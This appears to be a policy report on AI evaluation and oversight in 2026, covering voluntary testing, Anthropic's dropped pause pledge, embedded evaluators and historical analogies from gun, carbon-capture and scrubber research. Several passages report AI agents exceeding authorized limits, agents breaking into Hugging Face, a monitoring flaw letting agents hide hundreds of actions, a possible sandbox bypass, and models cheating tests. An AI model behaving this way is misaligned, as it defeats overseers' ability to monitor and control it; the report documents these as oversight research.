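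As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department name federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from developers. Security agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that getting this second opinion would take extra time and resources, which are scarce in a 30-day window. The proposal's weakness is that the centers work for the same agencies that run the benchmark, so they are much less independent of the Pentagon than of Anthropic and OpenAI.

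The NSA could keep its tasks secret and still publish how many it uses, how it scores them, how large the uncertainty is and how many models it has designated, without giving an attacker anything useful. CAISI did something similar when it reported DeepSeek's results on partly private benchmarks. The order allows this, but the NSA must consult the National Cyber Director, among others, and he was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing.

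## Is evaluation research of any use when no law requires it?

The US demand for AI evaluation that returned in 2026 rests on promises, so a company that ignores a bad result breaks no federal law. Whether testing is still worthwhile depends on how it is supposed to reduce risk.

### Apollo Research's account

Apollo Research is an evaluator that began work in 2023 and looks mainly for models that deceive their developers. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes the chain of causes that can end in harm from an AI system. A company decides how to train a model, the data and computing power shape what the model can do, and the company then gives it tools, internet access and users. Outsiders can intervene at every link by reviewing the training plans, the security of the weights, the release decision or the company's governance, or by testing the model itself. Apollo calls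 all of this auditing.

Testing a model helps most directly when testers find a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive, and the developer delays release or limits what the model can access. Tests can be worthwhile without catching every flaw. Reliable tests also help with alignment research, because a developer can discover before release that a model pursues the wrong goals, change the training and try again, as engineers normally do. Without such tests, the developer may discover the failure only after release, so its alignment methods have to work the first time. A convincing demonstration, such as a model that hacks better than any human, may also persuade officials to propose rules.

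Apollo listed eight assumptions behind this account, two of them about law. One is that regulations require independent outside audits. Apollo expected friction with developers to grow as models became both more profitable and more dangerous. It also expected developers who could choose their own auditors to favor cheap ones, which would lower safety as well as prices, so it wanted regulators to choose the auditors. The other assumption is that regulations require action after a worrying result. Otherwise, Apollo wrote, "there is not much point in doing audits".

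The laws passed since then are limited. Illinois will require an outside audit from 2028, but the developer picks the auditor, and the act does not set a test result at which a developer must hold back a model. Only one effect on Apollo's list, persuading officials, needs no existing law, since its purpose is to help get one passed. Much of the dispute over evaluation is about whether it persuades them.

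### The argument that evaluation does harm

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay posted on LessWrong in March 2026, is an attack on these two assumptions. Its writer advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and recommends ControlAI to donors as a better use of their money. The argument runs as follows:

1. A test reduces risk only if a bad result stops or changes something.
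2. No law makes a developer stop or change anything after a bad result. The writer knew of no model that outside tests had blocked, postponed or constrained.
3. Evaluators cannot apply the pressure themselves, because developers decide who gets access to a model, when, and on what confidentiality terms. METR's chief executive once told an interviewer that METR had worked under agreements that gave it no formal authority to alert anyone. Insiders told the writer that public criticism would cost them their access.
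4. Developers therefore receive free testing, at the expense of taxpayers and foundations, and can display it as a sign of responsibility.
5. The people and money involved would otherwise go into campaigning for the missing laws.

If the first four steps hold, evaluation is useless as a check on developers and perhaps useful to them as publicity. The conclusion that evaluation does harm, and that funders should stop investing in it, depends mostly on the last step.

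The writer also argues that developers should have to show that their work is safe before they continue, because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction and disagree about almost everything else. On this view, evaluators who look for dangers one model at a time leave the burden of proof with the public. The writer notes that UK AISI says its tests do not designate any system as "safe".

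### Replies to the essay

The claim that no such regulation exists was too strong. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, the EU's Code of Practice already called for outside evaluation of systemic risks. But nobody in the discussion named a model that an outside test had stopped, and the European Commission could not order a recall until August 2026. Legislators also seem more willing to require a test than to attach consequences to it. The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have required frontier companies to use a licensed auditor but, according to Transformer, would not have required them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

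Several commenters denied that evaluation competes with lawmaking. One argued that legislators find it convenient when the means of enforcement already exist, because the law then only has to require cooperation. Another described evaluation and legislation as a chicken-and-egg problem. Congress could set up a broad authority first and let it work out the technical details, but that takes more political will.

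Events in Illinois and the EU support this reply. The trade groups that opposed the Illinois audit cited a lack of certified auditors, and the EU's Code excuses a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Each competent evaluation group weakens that argument and makes that excuse harder to use. This is a good reason to have evaluators, but it doesn't show that the field needs as many people as it has, or that the next donation should go to testing rather than campaigning.

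Evaluators also do some campaigning. According to a September 2026 post by Apollo Research, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified in the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned models are getting worse, and proposed four steps. The essay objects that evaluators avoid the subject of extinction, and counts no mentions of the word on UK AISI's website, one on Apollo's and two on METR's. These counts are weak evidence, since a group can discuss the same danger as "catastrophic risk" or "loss of control".

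Evaluation can put the burden of proof on developers. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed that regulators make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. A developer would have to show, for instance, that it had considered all the serious threats, that its test tasks stand in for the dangerous activity, and that its testers had brought out everything the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the essay's writer considers an ally, concluded that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions. A strict version of their rule might therefore stop some models, but imposing it would take a law.

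One complaint about evaluators' independence is that their staff often come from the companies they test. A commenter replied that financial regulators also recruit from the industry they oversee, because few other people understand it. The other complaint, about control over access, is more serious, and the commenter thought it was the better criticism.

### When alarming results help the developer

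Anton Leicht discusses the publicity problem in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. He considers evaluation a cornerstone of AI safety policy and worries that its practitioners are damaging its future.

He first argues that news outlets and social media reward findings that a model can do something frightening, and give them nearly as much attention if the model did it in 1% of trials as in 50%. Developers benefit too, he argues, because a model that can scheme or help with a cyberattack must be capable. Since developers also decide which testers get access and which results to feature in their system cards, the documents they publish with a new model, an evaluator who wants to raise the alarm may end up helping to promote the model.

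The developer then releases the model anyway, and people get used to seeing alarming results without consequences. Leicht argues that if the results show serious danger now, evaluators should be calling loudly for a halt. If they only show where the technology is heading, as he believes, presenting them dramatically wastes credibility that evaluators will need later, and opponents of regulation can point to every harmless release as a false alarm.

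Leicht gives no measurements of how much developers gain, and his account fits some findings better than others. A demonstration of planning ability makes a model look impressive, unlike a list of ways around its safeguards. In 2026 a striking result also worked against a developer, when Anthropic held Mythos back from the public because of its hacking skills. But officials can use test results for publicity just as companies do, as Lutnick did with the DeepSeek evaluation.

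He proposes that each set of results come with a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and a note on whether it concerns the current model or future ones. Someone could later check whether the warning was right. The recommendation need not come from the evaluators, who would risk losing their access by opposing a release.

Leicht also warns that the same funders support evaluation groups and the policy organizations that want governments to require evaluations. Opponents can portray this as advocates creating demand for their sister organizations' work. The essay's writer faults evaluators for doing too little to get laws passed, while Leicht fears that they look too closely tied to the groups campaigning for those laws. If both are right, an evaluation group that started campaigning would address the first criticism but make the second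 problem worse.

### Tests that changed a decision and tests that didn't

A developer's own tests have had the clearest effect on a release. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. No US law required OpenAI to hold it back. The essay's claim was about outside evaluations, so this case does not refute it. OpenAI also had unusual reasons for caution that month, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and it was about to sign the White House accord.

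Outside testers have at least prompted repairs. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Another possible weakness could have let OpenAI's Codex agents get around their security limits and do anything on a computer that the user was allowed to do. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

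The vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable raise the same problem. The developers were willing to list them in their system cards, but Transformer does not report whether they were fixed, so readers have to rely on the companies to know whether the models became safer.

Mythos is the clearest case of tests having little influence. CAISI appears to have tested it just before the government restricted it. The center's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Transformer found CAISI equally peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. The government did postpone a model in 2026, a power the essay's writer wanted governments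 to have, but evaluation seems to have had little to do with it.

Legal power alone does not explain this. UK AISI cannot give developers orders either, but it appears to have more influence across its government. It contributes to regulatory work and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer's favorable view of testers calls for some caution, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports many evaluation groups. Even so, the British example suggests that officials may use results that no law requires them to read, provided they know and trust the people who produce them.

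### Anthropic's pledge to pause

From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a private substitute for the second law that Apollo assumed, because it attached consequences to test results. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards in place, and it committed to pausing development and deployment if they were not ready in time.

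The policy had some success. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that one of its models posed little risk, so it activated stricter safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaking without a policy like this one. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the written goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

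On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, all relevant to what evaluation can do when no law requires it.

One problem was that the test results were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments, but found that its own uncertainty made the case weak.

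Another was an "anti-regulatory political climate", in which governments put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. The third was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace these reasons to competition. Anthropic expected that if it stopped while others continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. They also describe a flaw in the old design. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This supports Apollo's case for independent auditors, since a company's interpretation of a test result is less reliable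 the more the result would hurt the company.

If Karnofsky is right, the federal reversals probably contributed to the change but were not its main cause. He wrote that he had mainly wanted to correct design flaws and that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. He had been pushing for the revision for about a year, so he started around when Trump revoked Biden's order, and the dates are consistent with either the reversals or the design flaws being the main cause.

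Critics felt misled, and one recalled in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. But it had always contained an escape clause, which from the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the false impression. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to think that admitting the limits was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't honor. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use it as an excuse.

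Anthropic replaced the pledge with a published roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a public report, every three to six months, on the risks of its models. The new policy requires outside review of those reports only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. The existing safeguards stayed in force.

### Uses that survive without a law

Work on finding and repairing flaws depends least on legal requirements, because developers that sell AI agents have their own reasons to want the flaws fixed. Leicht adds that assurance services covering a smaller range of abilities and risks have ordinary commercial customers and need little political support.

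Working out methods and rules in advance is also useful when no law requires it. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and describe these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. A voluntary practice thus became a legal duty in several places, even though Anthropic later weakened its own framework.

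Voluntary access can go deeper than what a law provides. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the team gets office space, company laptops and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. The Illinois act will entitle an auditor to unredacted documents, which is much less access.

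What the public learns depends on the contract. The terms of 2026 differed widely, even within one company:

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood | One researcher from each, on site for three weeks | A broad summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
| Anthropic, lowest level, including SecureBio | Narrow reviews | Anthropic must give permission |
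| Anthropic, middle level | More information | Evaluators may publish without approval |
| Anthropic, highest level, METR only | Close to an employee's | METR publishes; Anthropic may ask for the removal of narrow categories, and METR may say what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees |

Without a law, an evaluator cannot stop a release that the developer wants, test a model whose developer refuses, or hold a company to a promise it has decided to change. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and the startup Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the agreements fell short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling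 the White House accord, whose terms are weaker than the pledge.

Apollo Research now works inside this voluntary system but still has doubts. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. This warning applies Apollo's earlier assumption about action after worrying results to companies instead of regulators.

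A law requiring only a test of the finished model would not be enough either. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before release, so the NSA's 30-day window would come too late for them. Many of these risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

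## What happened to research in other fields when government support was withdrawn?

AI evaluators have faced political reversals for little more than two years, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. So slow damage, such as students choosing another subject, would barely show yet. Three other fields have longer records. American gun injury researchers lost most of their federal money after 1996. Carbon capture developers did not get the climate law they expected in 2010. Engineers who remove sulfur dioxide from power plant exhaust kept the law they relied on, although Congress changed its form.

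### Gun injuries after 1996

In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, studied gun injuries alongside car injuries. According to Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, the agency's evidence linking gun ownership to harm provoked Congress. In 1996 Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, added a clause to a spending bill that barred the CDC from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress also took away the $2.6 million the agency had been spending on gun injuries.

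The Dickey Amendment did not forbid firearm research, but CDC officials and researchers were unsure what they could still study. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* describes how they came to treat the clause as a ban. CDC spending on firearm research fell by 96% through 2012. By 2011 Congress had extended similar language to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Congress removed only a small sum in 1996, so the clause probably did more damage than the cut.

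Estimates of the remaining federal spending on gun violence research vary. The Trace (2024) reports an average of less than $500,000 a year from 2005 to 2015. Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, found $22 million over twelve years, or about $1.8 million a year. They probably counted more studies of suicide or alcohol that touched on guns only in passing. Both figures are very small for a cause of more than 30,000 deaths a year.

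Stark and Shah compared gun violence with 29 other leading causes of death. They calculated how federal research money and the number of papers normally rise with a cause's death rate, and then what gun violence would have received on that pattern:

- predicted: $1.4 billion and 38,897 papers, or about $36,000 a paper;
- actual: $22 million and 1,738 papers, or about $12,700 a paper.

Gun researchers had 1.6% of the predicted money and produced 4.5% of the predicted papers. Sepsis killed about as many people, yet federal agencies spent roughly 140 times as much on studying it. The comparison covers only the years after the amendment, so it cannot show how much of the gap the amendment caused. Injury research was poorly funded, and falls received even less money than guns relative to the deaths they caused. But researchers studying car crashes and poisonings, which are also injuries, had more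 money and published more.

In *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020) measured papers on gun violence as a share of all papers in the relevant sciences and used a statistical method to estimate the years in which the trend changed direction.

| Years | Gun violence's share of papers | Federal support |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | Rose 17.8% a year | CDC program, until the amendment |
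| 1996–2002 | No clear change | CDC money cut |
| 2002–2011 | Fell 8.4% a year | Very little; NIH also restricted by 2011 |
| 2011–2018 | Rose 20.4% a year | A few grants from 2013, but no money set aside by Congress |

The fall began about six years after the amendment, and Chien and colleagues suggest that researchers were still publishing work from earlier grants until then. By 2011 the share had dropped to a little under half its 2002 level (0.916⁹ ≈ 0.46). BioMed Central's *The U.S. Congress is back in the business of funding gun research* (2020), written by a gun researcher, reports that publishing fell by over 60% in 15 years. The two figures are fairly close, given that Chien and colleagues measured a share of a growing literature. Because of the delay before publishing falls, a count of AI evaluation papers in 2026 would be a poor measure of the harm done by decisions in 2025.

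### Who kept gun research going

The recovery started eight years before Congress again set money aside for gun violence research, and in that time some researchers had other funders while others worked without grants. HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding* describes a review of papers published from 1985 to 2022. It found that 47% had no funding, 38% had support from sources such as private foundations, 16% had NIH money and 11% had CDC money. Some papers had several funders. University salaries presumably paid for much of the unfunded work.

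The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, also continued to fund studies of gun injury, according to *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Congress had restricted the health agencies but not this one. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama told the health agencies in January 2013 that they could study the causes of gun violence. NIH then funded three studies explicitly on gun injuries, and the National Institute of Justice awarded nearly $2 million in 2014.

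In March 2018 Congress stated that the amendment did not prohibit research. In December 2019 it provided $25 million for fiscal 2020, split evenly between the CDC and NIH, and it provided the same amount the following year. Lin and colleagues' figures for five federal agencies add up to about $54 million a year in 2020–2022, of which nearly $50 million came from NIH and the CDC.

The number of papers rose by 86% between 2017–2019 and 2020–2022, and the number of clinical trials by 90%, HealthDay reported. Megan Ranney of the Yale School of Public Health, who worked on the review, took this as clear evidence that federal funding motivates researchers. The evidence is weaker for papers than for trials, because the number of papers would have risen by about 75% in three years at the growth rate Chien and colleagues found for 2011–2018. The new money probably mattered more for trials, which are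 expensive and which few people can run without a grant.

Some damage outlasted the funding shortage. Researchers can write a paper on their own time, but a national data system needs staff every year. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* (2025) repeats an earlier description of the data from the decades of low funding as "disordered and highly segmented" and suitable only for narrow studies. In 2019, researchers at the University of Michigan founded a consortium on gun injuries among children and teenagers. A network that grew out of it now collects and archives research teams' data.

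People therefore kept the field going, with help from foundations, universities and one agency outside the restriction. This was possible because much of the work was cheap. Federal support is still "precarious", according to Lin and colleagues, who cite recent proposals to end it.

### Carbon capture without a climate law

Carbon capture means separating carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust and storing it, usually deep underground. American Electric Power (AEP), one of the largest US utilities, tried it at its Mountaineer coal plant in West Virginia. At the time, Congress was considering a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions, which would have given coal plants a reason to buy the technology. The bill failed in the Senate in 2010.

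AEP and its partner Alstom had started a pilot in October 2009. It treated exhaust equivalent to 20 of the plant's 1,300 megawatts and captured up to 90% of its carbon dioxide. By May 2011 the pilot had run for more than 6,500 hours and stored over 37,000 metric tons about 1.5 miles underground. The next step was a system to treat exhaust from 235 megawatts, due to start in 2015. Power Magazine's *AEP Freezes Commercial-Scale CCS Project on Lack of Climate Policy* gives its cost as $668 million, of which the Department of Energy had offered to pay up to half.

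American Electric Power (AEP) put its commercialization of carbon capture on hold on July 14, 2011. In *AEP Places Carbon Capture Commercialization On Hold* (2011), the company said it could not win state regulators' approval to pass on to customers the cost of equipment that no federal law required. According to MIT's summary of the project, AEP had asked to raise its rates to cover $74 million, and West Virginia refused. The uncertainty also made it hard to attract partners.

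AEP named the weak economy as another cause, and coal was in trouble for other reasons. A month earlier the company had announced that it would close 6 gigawatts of coal capacity by 2014 because of new federal emission rules, Power Magazine reported. The failed bill may therefore not have been the only obstacle. It was still the one that the federal subsidy could not remove:

- federal offer: up to $334 million;
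- expected federal spending when AEP stopped: about $16 million, or roughly 5% of the offer.

The government was willing to pay half, but nobody would pay the other half.

A later project could use some of AEP's work. AEP committed to completing the engineering design, which incorporated lessons from the pilot, along with the environmental impact statement and a detailed schedule for the following phases. The pilot also left operating records and a known storage site. All of this would help most if a developer returned to Mountaineer or used a similar process, though a cost estimate from 2011 goes out of date.

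Engineers at Mountaineer could not continue as gun researchers did, because capturing carbon at a commercial scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars and cannot be done alongside a teaching job. Once the law was no longer expected, the project still had its documents and data, but it had no customer.

### Sulfur dioxide, where the law held

Sulfur dioxide from burning coal irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes it by bringing the exhaust into contact with a material such as limestone. London power stations used scrubbers in 1926, but American utilities bought hardly any before the government set national limits.

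Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, counted US patents on sulfur dioxide control. Before 1970 inventors filed no more than four successful patent applications a year, although the government had been funding research since the 1950s. In 1970 Congress required national air quality standards, and the count never fell below 76 a year afterward. They found that laws, together with one serious attempt at a law, explained 39% of the yearly variation in patents, while public research spending explained 4%.

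The 39% is probably too high, because the researchers had to judge in which years inventors were responding to a law. The jump after 1970 is harder to dismiss. Public money also had effects that patents do not record. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for a test facility that was key to the scrubber design now used around the world, and from 1973 it funded a regular conference. Before the late 1970s, only 20% of the co-author links in the conference papers joined different types of organization, such as a utility and a university. That share rose substantially after stricter standards in 1979.

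Inventors also responded to laws they expected to pass. Patents peaked in 1988, and experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed attributed this to an acid rain bill that the Senate had considered in 1987. Inventors expected Congress to require every coal plant to install cheap "dry" scrubbers, which remove less sulfur than the standard wet kind, and the EPA shifted its research toward them too. The bill failed, and the law that Congress passed in 1990 instead capped total emissions and let power plants trade permits. Most utilities switched to low-sulfur coal and put wet scrubbers on a few plants, so the large market for dry scrubbers never appeared.

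The developers of dry scrubbers predicted that a law was coming but were wrong about what it would require. AI evaluators run the same risk. A group that prepared in 2024 for SB 1047's broad audits would find the work in Illinois narrower.

The companies that sold scrubbers had an unstable market even while the law was in force. Their number in the United States grew from one to sixteen in the 1970s, and many later merged or left the market. When American demand was lower than they had hoped, the remaining firms sold to Germany and other European countries. Some AI evaluators, such as SecureBio and METR, have also found customers abroad through contracts with the European Commission.

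A government can safely stop paying for research once customers have a lasting reason to buy the results. Public research programs on scrubbers closed between 1992 and 1997 with little harm, because wet scrubbers were by then an ordinary product. Their capital cost had halved over twenty years, and their operating cost had fallen by 17% with each doubling of the total electricity produced using them. Plant operators held much of the knowledge behind these savings, having learned to prevent corrosion and blockages.

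A stable rule did not guarantee better technology. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) linked patents to the performance of 180 scrubbers. Under the standards of the late 1970s, most new coal plants had to remove 90% of their sulfur dioxide. Of the scrubbers installed under that rule, 44% removed exactly 90% and only 17% removed more. Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but did not increase the share of sulfur they removed. After the 1990 law rewarded utilities for every additional ton they removed, 73% of new scrubbers removed at least 95%, and Popp found that patents from the 1990s contributed to the improvement.

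Taylor and colleagues interpret the record differently, pointing out that the best wet scrubbers had already reached 95% removal by 1989 and that most of the improvement in performance and cost came before the 1990 law. Their findings and Popp's can both be right, since Popp measured what utilities bought, and a utility with a 90% removal target had no reason to pay for more. But Popp also checked whether the older inventions had gone unused until there was demand for them and found almost no sign of it, so some disagreement remains.

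### Where the comparison with AI fails

The largest difference between AI evaluation and these fields is money. Gun researchers had no rich industry that wanted their results, and AEP needed a regulator's permission to recover its costs. AI developers can pay for tests themselves and have commercial reasons to, and philanthropic funding grew after the reversals. A fall of 96% is therefore unlikely for people who test frontier models. Researchers on bias in AI relied on public money, so their position is closer to that of the gun researchers.

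AI evaluators are worse off than gun researchers in that they depend on companies for access. Stark and Shah could study gun deaths from public statistics without asking a gun manufacturer. An AI evaluator working without a grant, as many gun researchers did, could study only the models that companies choose to release.

Federal money for gun research took more than 23 years to return, whereas the US government signed a new order on AI testing less than 17 months after revoking Biden's. Evaluation groups may thus need to survive only a short gap in support, but a short gap harms them more. The 1970s scrubber design was still in use decades later, and old records of gun deaths remain useful. AI benchmarks go out of date much faster, and an evaluator who left the field for five years would have to relearn much of it. Archived tests would preserve far less of AI evaluation than AEP's engineering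 documents preserved of Mountaineer.

Finally, regulators could require a plant to remove 90% of its sulfur dioxide, and an inspector could measure whether it had. No comparable number exists for how safe a model is, so a stable AI law might not steer research as the Clean Air Act did. Legislators can more easily require a procedure, as Illinois has. Popp's results suggest that customers would then want evaluators to offer a cheaper way to meet the requirement rather than a better test.

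## How can a research program be built to survive a change of government?

Gun injury researchers kept working after losing most of their federal money, while the project at Mountaineer ended after the climate law its engineers expected failed to pass. An AI evaluation group can prepare for a change of government through its choices about whom it works for, what it builds and how much money it keeps in reserve. Six strategies are available, and most groups will need more than one because each fails under different conditions.

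### A law behind the client

Only a statute would stop a president from abolishing CAISI, the American center. Transformer notes that none of its main responsibilities is written into law, including its agreements with developers, its tests of foreign models and its role in coordinating other agencies.

The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would give the center a basis in law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call. Representative Obernolte, its sponsor, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a procedural rule kept the committee from exceeding the $20 million ceiling that the House Appropriations Committee had set.

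In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass a broader AI bill before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. That version would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Either way, appropriators would still decide the actual amount each year, because an authorization only permits spending.

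A statute establishing CAISI would have prevented only some of what happened to it in 2026. It might have prevented the latest name change, since Trump's order of September 29 applies to "non-statutory documents", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But the White House could still have removed a director after four days and told the center to stop publishing, unless the law protected the director's term or required public reports. Researchers who rely on the center's findings would benefit more from a legal requirement to publish than from a law that only established the center.

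Government bodies also close more often than their reputation suggests. Of the 426 federal organizations that Lewis (2002) tracked between 1946 and 1997 in *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality*, only 40% survived the period. Lewis notes that an influential earlier study looked only at agencies within cabinet departments, which could understate how many disappear. He argues that an agency's chances depend partly on how its founders designed it, so creating a program by statute may improve its odds but doesn't guarantee its survival.

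Seeking legal status for the center can have serious political drawbacks. Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 tied that status to an override of state AI laws, which turned most Democrats against the draft. Evaluators who supported the whole package could have gained a secure federal client but lost the Illinois audits. An evaluation group that campaigns for its own client also invites the suspicion Leicht described, that advocates are creating demand for their friends' work.

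Few research groups can get a law passed, but they can find out, before they accept a contract, which document obliges the client to buy evaluations and who can cancel it. The client's legal duty and its funding may come from different sources. For example, the European Commission's duty to supervise frontier models is in the AI Act, but the money for its testing contracts comes from a program that ends in 2027.

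### Clients in more than one country

A group that works for two governments loses only part of its income if one of them stops funding it. SecureBio and METR, both American evaluators, have won European contracts. Governments have also started to use the same tests, and a test that two governments already trust is easier to sell to a third. CAISI and UK AISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it outperformed GLM-5.2 on their shared cyber tests and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

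Working across borders takes staff time because each government has its own procurement forms, security rules and taxes. A small group may spend weeks on a bid that it loses. Some work is also closed to many foreign researchers, such as the NSA's classified benchmark, which requires cleared staff. Clients' interests may also conflict. Lutnick told CAISI to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation, while the Commission hires evaluators to help it enforce such rules on American companies. No evaluator is known to have lost American work for this reason, but a group with clients on both sides should expect to be asked about it.

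Having several government clients doesn't protect a program when those governments change direction together. Between February and April 2025, the British institute gave up work on bias, NIST deleted fairness from its research agreement, and NSF began to cancel grants on related subjects. A group that tested models for discrimination could have had clients in London and Washington and lost both within ten weeks. The EU, by contrast, bought work on sociotechnical risks in the same tender as its weapons tests. Clients therefore give more protection when they buy for different reasons than when, for example, they are worried about the same cyberattacks.

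### Tools that people use whoever governs

UK AISI's Inspect, a free, open-source tool for testing AI models, is a good example of evaluation work that does not depend on one government's rules. Researchers use it to define a task, let a model work through it in several steps inside a closed environment, and score the result. Inspect keeps detailed logs, so another team can repeat the test or examine what went wrong.

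The institute released Inspect in May 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. More than 240 people have since contributed code, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, has over 200 ready-to-run tests. METR built its own platform on Inspect. The American center also runs its evaluations with Inspect and has used it to build a system that searches test records for signs that a model cheated. The British tool remained part of American government testing after both institutes changed their names.

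Apollo Research replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the decision was difficult. Apollo would lose control over design choices, wait longer for new features, and spend perhaps weeks moving old tests across, introducing new bugs in the process. But sharing software would stop groups from solving the same problems separately. It would also make it easier to work for several clients, because Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests into the software its partners used.

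AI developers also build on Inspect, and UK AISI's Inspect site lists Anthropic's Petri among the extensions. In Petri, one AI model plays out scenarios with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, so that others would see its results as neutral. Meridian also works on Inspect. If a future British government closed UK AISI, Inspect's code would still be public and people outside government would know how to maintain it.

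Publishing methods gives the same protection to knowledge that is not code. UK AISI's playbook describes how to run untrusted software safely, control the cost of calls to AI companies' models, and host large open-weight models on supercomputers. Most teams work this out from scratch and seldom write it down. A group that lost its funding could leave such a guide behind, much as the Mountaineer engineers left their designs.

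#### When everyone uses the tool and few pay

Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, has managed the Inspect Evals collection under contract with UK AISI since January 2025. The collection's users include UK AISI, CAISI, METR and RAND. In autumn 2025 Arcadia asked for funding to grow its team from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* reports that it got enough for 1.2, because UK AISI's budget was tight and the contract now had to cover 20% value-added tax.

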